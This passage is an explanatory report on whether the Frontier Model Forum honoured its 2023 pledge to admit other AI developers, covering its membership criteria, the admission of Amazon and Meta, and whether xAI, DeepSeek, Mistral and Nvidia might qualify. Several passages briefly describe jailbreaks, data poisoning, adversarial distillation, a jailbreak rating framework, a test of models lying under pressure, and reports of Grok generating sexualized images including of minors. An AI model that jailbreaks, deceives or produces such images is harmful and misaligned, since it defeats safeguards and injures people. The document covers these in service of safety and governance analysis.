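# Did the Frontier Model Forum keep its pledge to admit other qualifying AI developers?

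## What did the Forum promise, and what must a new member show?

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body concerned with the safety of frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it on 26 July 2023. It is a non-profit corporation registered in Delaware under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers business leagues and trade associations, although it states that it does not lobby. Its About page lists three tasks: identifying best practices and supporting standards, advancing the science of AI safety and security, and helping companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. It concentrates on severe risks to public safety, such as biological and nuclear threats and advanced cyberattacks. Member firms fund it through fees, and its executive director, Chris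 Meserole, answers to a board of their representatives. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, one each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most hold policy or public-affairs posts at their companies.

Amazon and Meta joined the Forum later, under an invitation that its four founding companies made to other developers in the launch announcement. Whether the Forum has honoured that invitation depends a good deal on its wording.

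### The 2023 criteria and the pledge

The founders issued a joint text. In the copy that Anthropic (2023) published, membership is open to organizations that meet three conditions:

1. They "develop and deploy frontier models (as defined by the Forum)."
2. They "demonstrate strong commitment to frontier model safety, including through technical and institutional approaches."
3. They "are willing to contribute to advancing the Forum's efforts." The founders gave two examples of a contribution: "participating in joint initiatives" and "supporting the development and functioning of the initiative."

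Google's blog post *Frontier Model Forum* lists the same conditions word for word, but summaries tend to omit one. In *Big AI unites in Frontier Model Forum to focus on safe AI progress*, Bastian wrote on the news site The Decoder that the Forum was open to developers of frontier models who shared its commitment to safety, but left out the willingness to contribute. The bullet points at the top of Anthropic's copy mention developing frontier models and being willing to collaborate, but not a demonstrated commitment to safety. The contribution condition belongs in any summary because the Forum later turned it into an obligation to pay.

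The pledge appears directly below the conditions. The Forum "welcomes organizations that meet these criteria to join this effort" and to work with it on the safe and responsible development of frontier models.

The pledge contained few specifics. The founders set no target number of members and no date for reaching one. They described no application procedure and offered rejected companies no right of appeal. Some of this could have followed later, since they also promised to set up a charter, a working group and an executive board over the following months. Still, "membership is open to" is a stronger commitment than an invitation to get in touch. On an ordinary reading, a company that meets the conditions may join, and the Forum would owe at least an explanation to any such company it turned away.

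### What counted as a frontier model in 2023

The phrase "as defined by the Forum" causes the difficulty. The founders define a frontier model as a large machine-learning system that can handle many kinds of task and has abilities beyond those of "the most advanced existing models".

Read literally, this test excludes almost every deployed model. A released model is itself an existing model, so it cannot be more capable than the best existing model. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023, was among the most advanced existing models when the founders wrote the definition, and so fell outside it. A new model might qualify on the day of its release, compared with earlier models, but the company would no longer qualify the next day. Yet the first membership condition called for companies that both develop and deploy such models.

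More charitably, the founders may have defined the Forum's subject as models beyond the present generation because they were worried about the dangers those models would bring. The definition works as a description of what the Forum would study, but it is a poor entry test, and the founders cannot have applied it literally to themselves.

The definition left the founders discretion over whom to admit. An outside developer could not tell from the announcement how close its models had to be to the best ones, on which measurements, or for how long. The Forum could cite the same definition to admit or decline a company slightly behind the leaders. It could also change the definition, and did so within about a year.

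### The revised criteria

During its first financial year, from July 2023 to June 2024, the Forum set up new member criteria and "a corresponding application process for new members", according to its tax return for that year. Siviq, a website that republishes filings by US non-profits, has a copy of the return. The 2024 version of the Forum's *Membership* page, which already lists Amazon and Meta as members, gives the detailed criteria. The Forum kept the three headings of 2023 (capability, safety, contribution) and rewrote the criteria under each.

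On capability, a company must now show that it has the skills and means to "develop or deploy at scale frontier AI models". This is looser than the 2023 text, which said "develop and deploy". A company could now meet the condition if it mainly offers other developers' models to its customers, or if it trains a powerful model and keeps it in-house. It also has to show only that it is able to do this work, whereas the 2023 text required that it already be doing it. The words "at scale" make the condition stricter, since a developer with a strong model but few users might not satisfy them, though it is unclear whether they apply to development as well as deployment. The page is also inconsistent, as its introduction requires a clear ability to develop *and* deploy.

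When the Forum admitted Amazon and Meta in May 2024, it said in its announcement that every member had to show it was "actively building toward or deploying" frontier models. This third version of the requirement is the most generous of the three, because it covers companies that do not have a frontier model yet. But it is a paraphrase in a press release, so an applicant could not safely rely on it.

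The safety heading has grown most. Where the founders asked for "strong commitment", the revised criteria have four requirements:

- The company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose both public safety risks and societal risks.
- It must publicly disclose its guidelines for evaluating and mitigating those risks. Many large developers now do this in a safety framework, a published policy on how they assess severe risks from their models and what they do when such risks appear.
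- It must provide evidence of processes for reviewing the safety of its models throughout their lifecycle, and evidence that these reviews "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment".
- It must provide evidence that it supports AI safety research, including both evaluations by third parties and independent studies of the societal impact of frontier AI.

These requirements are stricter than anything in the 2023 text, which required no public statement and no outside research. The acknowledgement of risk could by itself exclude a company. If a developer's leaders regard talk of severe AI risk as exaggerated, it could carefully test every model and still be unable to join without changing its public position.

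The requirements are less demanding than they look, however, because a company can meet most of those under the safety heading with documents. The Forum set no minimum quality for the guidelines. The review process must be able to delay a release, but the company need not show that it has ever delayed one, and no outside auditor has to confirm any of this. The revised text is stricter, but it also makes it easier for applicants to tell whether they qualify. "Strong commitment" is a matter of opinion, whereas a company can check for itself whether it has published guidelines and whether its reviewers have the power to stop a launch.

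The contribution requirement is clearly stricter than it was in 2023. The founders then asked members to be willing to support the initiative's "development and functioning", which may have implied money, but they mentioned neither payment nor a period. Members must now commit to taking part in the Forum's workshops and activities and to supporting its safety efforts financially "for a minimum of three years". The Membership page gives no amount, so an interested company would have to ask how much it would be committing to pay.

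In 2023 the founders wrote that membership was open to organizations that met the conditions, which suggests that meeting them was enough. The revised page instead lists what member firms "must" show, and a company could meet every requirement without the Forum having committed to admit it. The page also says that the Forum seeks to admit members with the right abilities and commitments, which is arguably warmer than "welcomes", but the only visible way to respond is an e-mail address for enquiries. The tax return mentions an application process, which may well have forms, stages and deadlines, but none of them appear on the page.

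### The twelve-month definition

The Forum also replaced the definition that had made the capability condition so hard to apply. On its current About page, it uses "frontier AI" broadly for the state of the art in general-purpose models, but for membership purposes it defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models "that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". The comparison uses a range of conventional performance benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack.

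If a company applies on 1 December 2026, it needs a model that beats those in wide use since 1 December 2025 or earlier. Newer models, including the current leaders, don't count in the comparison. The applicant can therefore trail the leaders by up to about a year and still count as a frontier developer. The cutoff date moves forward every day, so a model that qualifies in December may no longer qualify the following summer.

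The Forum says its definition is "intentionally more expansive" than one limited to the current state of the art, because it wants to bring in more parties that can contribute to its work. The new wording fixed a faulty sentence, but it was also meant to make more organizations eligible, which bears directly on the pledge.

An outsider can apply the new test at least roughly, which was not possible with the old one, but several points remain open. The Forum has not fixed the range of benchmarks, and it is unclear whether a model must lead on each of them or only on balance. Because of the "or", a model that trails on ordinary benchmarks might qualify through its dangerous capabilities alone. "Widely deployed" has no threshold in users or revenue. The Membership page has no rule for a member whose own models fall more than a year behind, so it is unclear whether the test applies only at admission.

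The definition dates from 2024, most likely between late May and September. The same wording appears on an archived copy of the Frontier Model Forum's About page from that September. An older page of the Forum's site, archived on 20 May 2024, has no such definition and still carries the language of the launch, including the plan to set up a charter "over the coming months". That page was about the Forum's purpose and working methods, so the absence is weak evidence. Amazon and Meta joined on the same day, 20 May, according to the Forum's own list of its news. It is unknown whether the Forum judged them by the twelve-month test, the 2023 definition or something in between.

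### Who decides on admissions

No public Forum document identifies who accepts or rejects applicants. The closest is the Forum's tax return, which states that "voting members have the exclusive right to appoint members". Here "members" almost certainly means members of the board of directors rather than new member companies, because the statement answers a question about who elects the governing body. The Forum has one class of voting members, and the return explains that each of them appoints one member of the board.

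The Forum also reported on the same return that no governance decisions are reserved to its members or need their approval. If admitting a company counts as a governance decision, it rests with the board or with staff the board has delegated it to. This differs little in practice from a vote of the member companies, because each company appoints a director. Either way, employees of the applicant's competitors would have the last word. Apart from Meserole, the directors listed on the 2023–24 return came from the founding companies. None came from Amazon or Meta, although both had joined about six weeks before the year closed.

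The founders promised an advisory board of people from diverse backgrounds to help guide the Forum's strategy. In September 2024 the About page still included a plan for a global advisory board with leaders from academia and civil society. The current page has no mention of one. The board had no stated role in admissions even in the original plan.

### Three standards for judging the pledge

The founders' pledge gave few details, so whether they kept it depends on how much one takes it to promise. There are at least three reasonable standards.

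On the narrowest reading, the Forum kept its pledge if it refused no qualified applicant. This reading is closest to the 2023 text, which opened membership to developers that met the conditions but did not promise to recruit them. It is also the hardest to check, because neither the annual report nor the tax return gives the number of applications or refusals, and a rejected company might prefer to keep quiet.

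A more demanding standard is that the Forum actively sought members. An organization that only waited for companies to contact it could meet the narrow standard but would fail this one. The word "welcomes" hardly implies active recruitment by itself, but the later texts give that reading some support. The Forum wrote that it seeks to admit capable and committed companies, and it widened its definition to include more of them. Evidence of recruitment would be invitations, public calls for applicants, or signs that the Forum had helped a promising candidate meet the criteria.

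The broadest standard is that the Forum's membership kept up as the set of leading developers changed. This standard rests more on the Forum's purpose than on its pledge. In May 2024, Meserole described that purpose as making sure that the most advanced AI systems are as safe as possible, and a body with that aim falls short if several developers of such systems stay outside. This standard is the easiest to check, because the list of members is public and the twelve-month definition gives a rough test for other developers. But it can be unfair to the Forum, because a company may choose not to join, and its absence would not then show that the Forum had broken its pledge.

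## Who has joined since 2023?

Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024, nearly ten months after its launch. They are still the only new members on record, more than three years after the Forum pledged to admit other developers.

### The admission of Amazon and Meta

According to its announcement, the Frontier Model Forum required both companies to be "building toward" or deploying frontier models, a loose test of capability, and to have "a demonstrated track record of building safety mitigations into their development process". The Forum did not specify which models it had considered or what evidence of safety work the companies had supplied.

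In Meta's statement, Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, described the Forum as a way to continue the company's work on a safer and more open AI ecosystem and to share best practices with the rest of the industry. In Amazon's statement, David Zapolsky, its general counsel and head of global public policy, wrote about technology that customers trust and safeguards that protect consumers. Neither man named a model or mentioned the severe risks the Forum focuses on.

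### What the two firms had in May 2024

Meta had the stronger claim on capability. In April 2024 it had released Llama 3, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. It was still training a version with more than 400 billion. Under the Forum's twelve-month definition, which it may not yet have adopted, the model to beat in May 2024 was GPT-4, which had been out for fourteen months. According to scores published by Meta and OpenAI, the 70-billion-parameter version did better than the original GPT-4 on HumanEval, a test of writing code, and worse on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Whether it met the definition would have depended on how the Forum weighed the benchmarks. But Meta was clearly building toward a frontier model with the largest version, which it released in July.

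Amazon's own models were further behind. None of the Titan models it sold through Bedrock, its cloud service for AI models, matched GPT-4. Reuters had reported in November 2023 that Amazon was training a much larger model, code-named Olympus, but the company did not release its first competitive family, Nova, until December 2024. Bedrock did offer strong models from other developers, including Anthropic's Claude 3.

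Whether Amazon met the capability condition depends on which wording applies. It probably did not meet the 2023 wording, because the models it developed were not at the frontier and the frontier models it deployed were Anthropic's. The revised criteria let a company qualify by deploying frontier models at scale, which Amazon was doing. Amazon also met the looser wording of the announcement if the Reuters report was right. The Forum has not said which wording it relied on.

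Amazon's admission suggests that the Forum interpreted its capability condition generously. But Amazon had finished investing $4 billion in Anthropic two months before joining and was that company's main cloud provider, so a start-up with models no better than Amazon's Titan models probably couldn't count on the same treatment.

The two newcomers had both signed the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from leading AI companies in July 2023, which included testing models for biological and cyber risks. Both had also published accounts of their safety policies before the UK's AI Safety Summit that November. Neither had a safety framework with defined danger thresholds until February 2025, but Microsoft, one of the founders, published its own framework that same month. The Forum evidently accepted less formal evidence of safety practices in 2024, at least from large companies.

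After Amazon and Meta joined, the Forum's operating revenue rose from $2 million in the 2024 financial year to $3 million in 2025, according to its annual report. That is $500,000 per firm in both years, counting four members in the first and six in the second. This would fit an equal annual fee, but that is a guess, because the Forum has not published its fees and the revenue may include other money. The report also describes the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme of grants to outside researchers. The only companies among the fund's listed supporters are the Forum's four founders, probably because the fund dates from late 2023, before the other two firms joined.

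### The membership record since then

A June 2025 copy of the Forum's Membership page lists Amazon, Meta and the four founders as the current members. The six directors in the December 2025 annual report come from the same companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an issue brief dated 12 May, also names these six companies.

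The latest dated membership list comes from the Forum's executive director. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 4 June 2026 that the Forum had six member firms, including Meta.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page, the closest thing to an official log, includes a dated list of news. The only admissions listed are those of Amazon and Meta. The newest item on the page is an issue brief of 31 July 2026, but the news entries stop in February 2026. The page is therefore good evidence that no other company joined between May 2024 and early 2026, but weaker evidence for the months after that.

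Archived copies of the Frontier Model Forum's homepage are not a reliable guide to when members joined. A copy from November 2026 still shows only the four founders, although Meserole had given Congress a list of six members five months earlier.

### Is Meta still a member?

The Forum's November 2026 framework for rating jailbreaks raises some doubt about Meta. Jailbreaks are techniques that reliably get a model to give up information or abilities that its safeguards should restrict. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that the framework scores jailbreaks useful in cyberattacks on capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. The combined scores place each jailbreak in a tier so that a company can fix the most dangerous ones first. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability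 gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the framework to CVSS, the scoring system security teams use to rank software flaws.

The Forum published the framework with statements from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta. Three of the five people quoted were on the Forum's board, according to the annual report. Meta's director, Polina Zvyagina, was not quoted.

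A missing quotation is poor evidence that a company has left. Meta may have played no part in this project, or its press office may have been slow. In its statement, Anthropic thanked security experts "across member companies" without naming the companies. Members also work together in smaller groups. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* described three of the six sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one in breach of the owner's terms. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were still members two months later.

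The same three companies have also been planning a separate body. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relayed a report by The Information that they hoped to launch it by early 2027 to set standards for testing models and reporting incidents. The plan is another case of some Forum members cooperating without the rest, though it doesn't suggest that any of them are leaving.

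Meta was a member in June 2026. Its status in December 2026 is unconfirmed because no member list dated after June has been found.

### What outsiders miss

A developer outside the Forum can still read most of what the Forum writes. Between October 2023 and July 2026, the Forum published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports on subjects such as biosafety thresholds, third-party assessments and the security of AI agents. Outsiders can sometimes comment too. The jailbreak framework is open for public feedback until 21 December 2026, although the Forum will consult its members when it reviews the responses. Member firms have more influence over the Forum's documents, because many of the documents record what members do or have agreed on. The May 2025 brief on biosafety thresholds, for example, describes an emerging industry consensus.

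The larger loss is access to information that the Forum does not publish. In March 2025 the member firms signed a voluntary agreement to share sensitive findings with one another. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists three kinds of information that it covers:

- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data.
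- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorized access to models or to manipulate them, including who might be behind an attack and how they might get in.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

If a member finds a prompt that gets its model to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, it can share the prompt with the other members, who can then test and fix their own models before an attacker tries it. An outside developer might learn of the problem only when someone publishes or uses the prompt.

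The agreement also limits how recipients may use the information. The Forum lists nine permitted uses, including threat detection, model evaluations, safety research and incident response planning, and restricts all of them to safety and security. For example, a member may create synthetic training data to close a known safety gap, but it may not use a rival's findings to make a better product. The Forum says the arrangement protects intellectual property and complies with antitrust law. Antitrust is a real concern because six large competitors are exchanging information in private.

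The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 members had used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had helped them make their models safer. The Forum had also used the agreement to write guidance and build evaluation datasets for dual-use prompts, which are requests in biology or cybersecurity that could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose. It planned to share some of its tools more widely, including some too sensitive to release publicly.

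These are the Forum's own claims, and they are hard to assess. The update gives no figures for how much members shared, describes no specific flaw that a company fixed as a result, and does not break down contributions by firm. Outsiders therefore cannot distinguish a member that only received information from one that supplied most of it. The agreement clearly gives members something that outsiders lack, but outsiders cannot tell how useful it is.

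The Forum's information-sharing agreement could become more valuable if the US government relies on it. In his testimony, Meserole urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information about frontier AI instead of creating new ones, and cited the agreement as an example. Developers outside the Forum can make voluntary arrangements with the government, as many AI companies have, but these don't connect them to competitors, who are often the first to see a new kind of attack.

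A company may not need to be a member to take part in the sharing arrangement. Meserole called it a "side agreement", which suggests that it is separate from the terms of membership. In February 2026, the Forum announced that it intended to try sharing with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies". In May it was still working on this and had not named any company that would take part. In its brief from that month, the Forum inconsistently calls its six members "the organizations at the frontier of AI development" and then sets out the plan to include other frontier companies.

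Such a pilot would give outside developers the most useful part of membership, perhaps without the three-year financial commitment. The Forum could also work with developers that meet its criteria without giving them a board seat.

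## Which developers outside the Forum might have qualified?

At least one developer outside the Forum, xAI, appears to have met most of the published criteria since 2025. Anyone can compare a company's models and safety documents with the criteria, but there is almost no public record of whether companies applied, so xAI's absence doesn't mean the Forum turned it away.

### Testing DeepSeek-R1 for capability

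The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model trained to reason step by step, on 20 January 2025. To count as a frontier model under the twelve-month definition, R1 had to outperform the models already in wide use on 20 January 2024. The strongest of these was probably GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had released in November 2023. People were also using Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and Google's Gemini Pro, but both were generally weaker. Google had announced the more capable Gemini Ultra in December 2023, but the public could not use it until February 2024, about three weeks after the cutoff.

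The table below shows percentage scores published by DeepSeek and OpenAI. Besides MMLU, it covers GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MATH, a set of competition problems. The last column adds OpenAI's o1, one of the leading models when R1 came out but far too new to count.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | o1 (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 90.8 | 84.7 | 91.8 |
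| GPQA Diamond | 71.5 | 42.5 | 75.7 |
| MATH | 97.3 | 64.3 | 96.4 |

R1 passed comfortably. The comparison is inexact because the companies prompted their models differently and DeepSeek used a 500-problem selection from MATH, but these differences can hardly explain gaps of around 30 points. The margin on MMLU is smaller, but R1 still beat the original GPT-4, which had scored 86.4, higher than GPT-4 Turbo. R1 trailed o1 on two of the three tests, so a definition limited to the best current models might have excluded it.

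On capability alone, DeepSeek qualified for the Forum in January 2025. The Forum's capability criterion applies to the company as well as the model, and DeepSeek had shown that it could train a frontier model. Within a week of R1's release, its chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store.

### The same test in late 2026

A company applying in early December 2026 must meet a much higher standard, because the models it has to outperform include Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

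GLM-5, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in February 2026, has mixed results against Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. By Z.ai's figures, it scored 86.0% on GPQA Diamond, below Gemini's 91.9%, but did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, when both models could use tools (50.4% to 45.8%). On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software vulnerabilities, GLM-5 scored 43.2% and Claude about 51%. GLM-5 would have qualified easily in February, when the models that counted scored no more than about 80% on GPQA Diamond. Whether it qualifies now would depend on how the Forum weighs the benchmarks, and a newer Chinese model would have a better chance.

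xAI could not rely on Grok 4.1, which came out in November 2025, a day before Gemini 3 Pro. It has aimed higher since. According to Constantin (2026), in *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today*, the company planned to launch a model in July 2026 to compete with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Both are newer than the models it would have to beat, so even a near miss might be enough. But a launch target is not a benchmark score, and on this evidence xAI's current capability claim is only probable.

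### xAI against each criterion

xAI is Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok models. It is now part of SpaceX, and its website had adopted the name SpaceX Super Intelligence by October 2026, as SpaceXSI's *Introducing the SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network* (2026) shows. It has the strongest claim of the outside developers considered here.

xAI could argue that it qualified on capability from August 2024, when it released Grok-2. It reported that the model scored 87.5% on MMLU and 56.0% on GPQA. The original GPT-4, one of the strongest models a year earlier, had scored 86.4% and about 36%. xAI also had its own data centre and offered Grok to subscribers of the social network X, so it could develop and deploy models at scale.

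xAI published its safety documents later, starting with a draft framework in February 2025 and a full one that August. The next version, dated 30 December (xAI, 2025), covers malicious use and loss of control, and has a section on "operational and societal risks". That probably meets the Forum's requirement to acknowledge both public safety and societal risks, although xAI calls specific loss-of-control scenarios "speculative". The document also meets the disclosure requirement, because it is public and explains how xAI evaluates and mitigates risks.

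The review requirement is harder to judge. The Forum wants evidence that reviews may delay or suspend deployment. In the December framework, xAI described pre-deployment reviews of benchmark results and safeguards, and set two numerical conditions for deployment. A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate had to stay below one in two on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, which is a very loose limit. As written, these conditions could delay or suspend a deployment, but xAI weakened them by allowing itself to release a model if it judged that the benefits outweighed a risk found by a particular benchmark.

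The version effective 30 June 2026 fits the Forum's wording better and makes the link to deployment much clearer (xAI, 2026). xAI's evaluations are now "a precondition for release of our models for public use", and it will proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. It also promised a full risk assessment at least once a year, and said that it may run smaller evaluations after events such as a model update or a serious incident. But the section on risk acceptance refers to risk tiers and safety margins without giving figures, so an outsider can no longer check a model against the two limits from December.

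The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine developers, found no procedure at xAI connecting a breached threshold to a deployment decision. But the institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, nearly four weeks before xAI's new framework took effect. The new framework sets out such a procedure. It is unknown whether xAI has ever delayed a release because of a review, but the Forum doesn't require that.

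xAI has some evidence of outside evaluation. In December it cited independent assessments which found its models less capable than human professionals at realistic cyberattacks. It had also worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, on its test of restricted questions, and with SecureBio, the research organization RAND and others to identify the steps in weapons development that Grok should not help with. The June framework still mentions expert red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, but drops the names of these partners. xAI's weakest point under the safety heading is support for independent studies of societal impact. Neither framework offers an example. In December, the company listed an employee survey and measurements of its own use of AI among the things it might publish, but both are internal.

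The Forum could also object to xAI's record in practice, because the Forum lists its safety requirements under the heading "track record of safety". The Future of Life Institute gave xAI an F for current harms, and reviewers cited reports that Grok had produced sexualized images of people, including minors, on a large scale.

Still, xAI is not clearly below every existing member. In the institute's previous edition, from winter 2025, an independent panel ranked xAI's safety practices fourth and those of Meta, a Forum member, sixth, though both received a D. In July 2026 Meta was fourth with a D+ and xAI seventh with an F. The institute's standards are much stricter than the Forum's, and even Anthropic received only a C+, so a low grade does not show that a company fails the membership criteria.

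Willingness to contribute is the only criterion for which there is no direct evidence about xAI. In December 2025, the company listed "industry best practices from the Frontier Model Forum (e.g., red-teaming protocols)" among the standards it consulted. The Forum's publications are open to anyone, so this shows that xAI knew of the Forum's work, but not that it would commit to three years of fees and workshops. In the June 2026 version of the document, xAI kept its references to two general risk-management standards but removed the one to the Forum. It may have lost interest, or it may have dropped the reference while rewriting the document around the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which supplies much of the new terminology.

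### Nvidia, Mistral and DeepSeek

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, also develops the open-weight Nemotron models and offers other developers' models through its software and cloud services. Its own models are not usually among the leaders, but, like Amazon, it could qualify by deploying frontier models at scale. Nvidia has also published a framework for assessing frontier risks. It plausibly qualifies, but confirming this would require better evidence on its review processes and support for outside research.

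Whether the French developer Mistral would have passed the capability test in early 2024 depends on the date. On 26 February 2024, it released Mistral Large, which scored 81.2% on MMLU. GPT-4 had then been out for just under twelve months, so the test would have compared Mistral Large with GPT-3.5, which scored 70.0%. Less than three weeks later, GPT-4 had been out for a year, and Mistral Large would probably have failed. The Forum had not yet published the definition, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that Mistral was close to the threshold in 2024. Its capability claim looks weaker now, since it has mostly compared its recent flagship, Mistral Large 3, with other open-weight models.

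Mistral's larger problem is safety. The Future of Life Institute ranked it last of the nine companies and found no published safety framework. According to the institute, Mistral's leaders consistently downplay frontier risk and sometimes dismiss it. The Forum's members must publicly acknowledge such risks, so to join, Mistral would need to change its public position and publish guidelines.

DeepSeek met the capability requirement with R1, but the institute says it also has no published safety framework. The institute's reviewers found no mention of tests for biological, chemical or cyber risks in the documentation for DeepSeek's later V4 model. The company may run such tests privately, but that would not satisfy the requirement to disclose its guidelines.

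| Company | Capability | Safety | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Met in August 2024, probably still met | Published framework and release reviews; weak evidence of support for societal research | No known commitment |
| Nvidia | Plausible through deployment | Published framework; reviews and outside research unclear | No known commitment |
| Mistral | Borderline in 2024, doubtful now | No published framework; leaders play down frontier risk | No known commitment |
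| DeepSeek | Met in January 2025 | No published framework | No known commitment |

The last column should not count heavily against any of the four, because companies seldom announce that they are willing to join an organization before they join it. The column would probably have looked the same for Amazon and Meta before May 2024.

### Companies that signed wider commitments

Another way to look for possible members is to check two lists of signatories. The first is of the 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the day after Amazon and Meta joined the Forum. They included all six Forum members. The other ten were Cohere, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Nvidia signed later.

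The signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. If all ten outsiders had kept these promises, they would have met much of what the Forum required under its safety heading. But more than a year after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework from Mistral or Z.ai. It gave companies without a framework a little credit for signing such commitments, though one of its reviewers dismissed the commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

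Signing also required no particular level of capability. IBM and Samsung both signed, though neither had a model close to GPT-4 in May 2024. The Seoul list is therefore a poor guide to which developers the Forum could have admitted, though it does show which companies were willing to make a public promise on safety.

The White House commitment of September 2026 has a shorter and more relevant list of signatories. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Four belonged to the Forum when its director last listed the members in June, and Nvidia and xAI are not known to have ever joined. Amazon and Microsoft, both Forum members, did not sign. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) identifies Musk, who attended the meeting, as a SpaceX executive, so some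 accounts list SpaceX instead of xAI.

The six companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, to give oversight staff enough authority, and to accept independent assessments. An independent committee of each company's board is to review reports on the company's internal controls. These commitments overlap with the Forum's requirements on reviews and third-party evaluation, but they are promises about future conduct, and the Forum requires evidence of existing processes. Signing them could therefore at most support a membership application. Duball also reported that the White House had announced no enforcement mechanism.

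The list weakens one possible explanation for the Forum's size, that outside developers object to all joint safety work with its members. Nvidia and xAI were willing to make safety commitments alongside four Forum members, and their chief executives appeared in public with those companies' leaders.

### Why these companies might be absent

There is no known public record of xAI, Nvidia, Mistral or DeepSeek applying to join the Frontier Model Forum, being invited or refused, or saying they did not want to join. The Forum's dated announcements mention nothing of the kind, though an application could have stayed private.

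The simplest explanation is that the companies never applied. There is good reason to believe this of xAI in 2023, because it had no frontier model when the Forum launched. Futurism's *Extracurricular Clubhouse* remarked at the time that Meta and xAI had been "left on the sidelines", but xAI's own records show that it began training Grok 1 around August 2023, the month after the launch. The lack of a model does not explain xAI's absence after Grok-2.

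xAI may also have had little interest in joining. Musk sued OpenAI, one of the Forum's founders, in 2024, and membership would have meant sharing sensitive findings with it. Nvidia may have less need for the Forum because it can influence AI safety through its chips and software, and it has publicly backed open-weight models. In July 2026, Nvidia and 24 other companies signed a letter supporting such models (James, 2026, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign it. Companies can also work on safety elsewhere, for example in the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose formation SiliconANGLE covered that month in *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026). These are possible motives for staying out, but none of these companies is on record as giving one.

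The best explanation for the absence of Mistral and DeepSeek is that they do not meet the safety criteria. If neither has published guidelines yet, the Forum's rules would allow it to reject either company on that ground alone. The same explanation fits xAI before 2025, but much less well afterwards.

DeepSeek and other Chinese developers would be very unlikely to get in even if they met every written criterion, because of geopolitics. The criteria do not mention nationality, but all six known members are American, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have used the Forum to share information about Chinese companies copying their models. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused DeepSeek of doing this. The US government put Zhipu under export restrictions in January 2025, which would complicate any exchange of sensitive technical information. By July 2026 it was considering a ban on Chinese models, according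 to James.

Refusal is the explanation with the least evidence. The Forum's directors admitted Meta and Amazon, which compete with the founders. The directors work for applicants' competitors, so they could still have a commercial motive to keep a company out, and the criteria give them enough discretion to do it. Refusing xAI would be hardest to justify under the published criteria, at least since it adopted a full safety framework in August 2025. Neither xAI nor the Forum has publicly said whether xAI applied.

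## Did the criteria shut out smaller and open-source developers?

The Forum's criteria exclude most small AI developers, because few of them can train a model nearly as capable as the leaders' or deploy one at scale. The criteria don't exclude developers of open-weight models, but of the companies that have joined, only Meta is known mainly for such models. Critics raised both issues in the summer of 2023, before the Forum had admitted anyone or published its detailed criteria.

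### What critics said in 2023

Some early complaints were about which companies were missing. Harrison Dupré, in *OpenAI and Google Form New Group to Self-Regulate Their AI*, thought Meta might have reason to complain about "the snub" because it had advanced models on the way, but that Musk and the newly launched xAI probably did not. ITPro's *Big Tech AI alliance has ‘almost zero’ chance of achieving goals* also noted the absence of Meta and Amazon's cloud division, and said both supported wider access to AI models. Neither article reported that any of these companies had asked to join. Meta and Amazon became members in May 2024, which greatly weakened the complaint.

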